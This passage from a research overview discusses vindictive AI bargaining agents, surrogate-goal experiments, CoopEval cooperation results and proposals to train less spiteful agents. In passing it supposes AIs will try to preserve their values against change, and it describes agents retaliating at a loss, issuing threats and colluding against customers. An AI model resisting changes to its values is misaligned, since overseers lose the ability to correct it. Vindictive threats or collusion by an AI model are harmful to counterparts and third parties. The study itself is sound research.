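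This difference matters a lot in the adoption game. A developer that expects clashes to do little damage could build a tougher agent from the start, even if the agent never changes its demands during a negotiation. In the worked example with q = 0.5, a developer that expected to lose 3 instead of 7 from a clash would adopt every time instead of 57% of the time. The Center quotes a similar worry from Oesterheld, that people who expect to use such a scheme in 20 years might train their AI systems differently in the meantime. The Center hasn't settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

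DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each agent will prefer to join the scheme, and none will end up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others. The Center lists several assumptions that it wants to relax or understand better. One is that the agents commit at the same time, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that announces its commitment first. Another is that they can check exactly how the others would have behaved in different circumstances, which no current inspection of a language model can establish. A third is that they don't expect counterparts who stay out of the scheme to punish those who join.

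AIs could also lose the option by accident. The Center gives the example of a developer that forbids its AI from changing its own values without human approval. This is a sensible safety rule, but it could prevent the AI from adopting a safer way to bargain if no human were left to approve it. The Center plans to test whether current models make hasty commitments that would rule out these schemes later. It says models are so far mostly poor at reasoning about them.

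### Surrogate goals in language models

A surrogate goal gives threats a harmless target. Suppose Bob has an AI agent, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless the agent gives her what she wants. Bob could make his agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

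Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to build such agents. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. They wanted the model to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. They sampled 20 answers for each scenario.

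Researchers tried four ways to give a language model surrogate goals. The simplest was to explain the goals in the prompt. Another was to fine-tune the model on examples. In a three-step method, they asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a decision in a fresh conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals. The fourth method was the same, except that they used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method came close, and the simple prompt did much worse.

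An agent with a surrogate goal shouldn't try to stop people from burning money when no threat is involved. The researchers tested this with 1,216 scenarios that involved burning money but no threats. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points, and the simple prompt by more than 10 when the model answered without reasoning first. The researchers preferred the three-step method overall.

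These results are encouraging, but the models could only give in or refuse. They also included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, leaving usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Some models also gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones until the researchers told them not to. More importantly, nobody tested whether a threatener would switch to the harmless threat. Alice has no reason to prefer it if both work equally well, so Bob might have to make his agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. Alice would also have to believe that the agent really cares.

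If Alice's agent is vindictive and values harm to Bob for its own sake once he has refused it, it gains nothing from burning money and may insist on running the advertisements. The manufacturers' scheme with the outside investor doesn't have this weakness, because a firm whose agent fails to reach a deal still loses its share of the saving.

### Refusal to deal, reputation, mediators and contracts

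Plain agents can also make vindictiveness less profitable by dealing with someone else. In the worked example, a vindictive agent gets 7 from each plain partner who stays and nothing from those who leave, so it does worse than a plain agent if more than 29% of them leave. Ao and Wu's equilibrium, in which users of a moral AI refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't use it, relies on the same kind of pressure. This pressure fails when there is only one possible supplier, or when nobody can recognise a vindictive agent before negotiations begin.

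*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate. It tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public-good game. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which the models that earned more became more common.

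| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with each partner's record visible | 0.32 | Not measured |
| New partners, with the records of their past partners also visible | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everybody can read in advance. Contracts make players pay each other depending on what they do. The models wrote and voted on proposals for both. One good proposal was often enough, since the other models could recognise it and vote for it. The weaker models sometimes failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating was in their interest, which explains most of the gap between mediators and contracts before selection.

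Reputation was surprisingly bad at encouraging cooperation, and showing the models more of the history made it worse. They were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history. If other models behave like this, an agent gains little by building a record of restraint, and reputation alone is less likely to discourage vindictive agents.

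Tewolde and colleagues tested cooperation within the games, not the choice of a disposition, but mediators and contracts can be adapted to the adoption game. Suppose a mediator promises to supply plain agents if both principals delegate, and a vindictive agent if only one does. At q = 0.2, a principal gets 5 if both delegate, and at most 3.6 if it stays out while the other delegates. If the other principal stays out, delegating is just as good as installing a vindictive agent. Delegating is therefore never worse than staying out, but only because the mediator is prepared to use a vindictive agent.

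A contract could require anyone who installs a vindictive agent to pay the other side 2.5. Adopting alone would then earn 4.5 instead of 7, and restraint would be the best choice whatever the other side did. At q = 0.2, both principals would want to sign, because they would otherwise average 3.6. In Chicken, a principal that expects the other side to back down may refuse to sign because it hopes to get 7. Both sides would also need to agree on what counts as a vindictive agent and be able to prove that one had been used.

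Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the arrangements except the more limited kind of reputation can support cooperation among self-interested players in a strong sense. They also note that everyone defecting remains an equilibrium, so none of the arrangements guarantees cooperation. Cooperation between agents can also harm other people. If two sellers' agents signed a contract to stop undercutting each other, they would be cooperating by this standard, but their customers would pay higher prices.

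### Training agents to be less vindictive

Developers could also try to avoid creating the disposition. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, use "spite" for any tendency to value frustrating others for its own sake, which includes vengefulness. They focus on what an AI values because AIs will probably try to preserve their values, so an early change might last even if other safety work fails.

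Many of their proposals concern how developers choose and score training tasks. Developers could score agents on their own results instead of their margin over an opponent, which would remove one pressure towards vindictiveness. They could use fewer zero-sum tasks and fewer that resemble the game of Chicken. They could also filter out examples of people taking pointless revenge, or search for situations that provoke an agent into spite and train it to respond differently.

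The search matters because ordinary training can miss the problem. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. Nobody betrays anyone, so the punishment never happens during training and the agents never learn that it is excessive. The first real betrayal or misread message could then set off a response that no developer has seen.

A developer that makes its agents less spiteful may put its customers at a disadvantage, since others may offer worse deals to an agent they think is less spiteful. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because other agents may not know how spiteful a particular AI is or may already have settled on a strategy. If they are right, a vindictive disposition would also win few concessions, so restraint puts a developer at a serious disadvantage only when vindictiveness would have been profitable.

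Macé and colleagues think that reducing spite in AIs is moderately more likely to help than to do harm. But they also want AIs to remain able to punish uncooperative behaviour, and they have no reliable test for whether an agent is punishing somebody to deter future wrongs or because it wants to hurt them. Nor are they confident that developers can reduce spite in an AI that already has the wrong goals, because nobody yet understands well enough how training shapes what such an AI wants. They present their proposals as ideas for research and don't report any experiments.

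### Agreements between developers or states

If the adoption game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, developers would need inspections and penalties to enforce an agreement. They might also need permission from competition authorities, since rival companies that agree on how hard their products may bargain could be accused of acting as a cartel.

Existing laws mostly regulate what people do, not their dispositions. Extortion is a crime in most countries, and a firm whose agent threatens to sabotage a supplier could break the law whether or not the agent is vindictive. Refusing a deal, however, is usually legal. The EU's AI Act bans some systems that manipulate or deceive people in ways that cause significant harm, but a tough negotiator need not deceive anyone. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to addressing dispositions. It lists conflict with other AI systems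 among the model tendencies that developers should consider when they look for serious risks, but it doesn't single out a tendency to retaliate at a loss or set a limit on one.

Rules for war go further in restricting revenge. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on civilians as reprisals, though not every state has joined it. In 2024, the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. A fully automatic version of Perimeter, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, would conflict with that principle, but a human commander's decision to launch in revenge would not.

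Agreements may work better if they change how restraint is seen, as the British army did when it declared that officers could honourably apologise instead of duelling. If the adoption game is a stag hunt, this could be enough, provided each side can verify that the other has changed. Verification is difficult with AI because inspectors may miss a disposition that appears only after somebody has wronged the agent.
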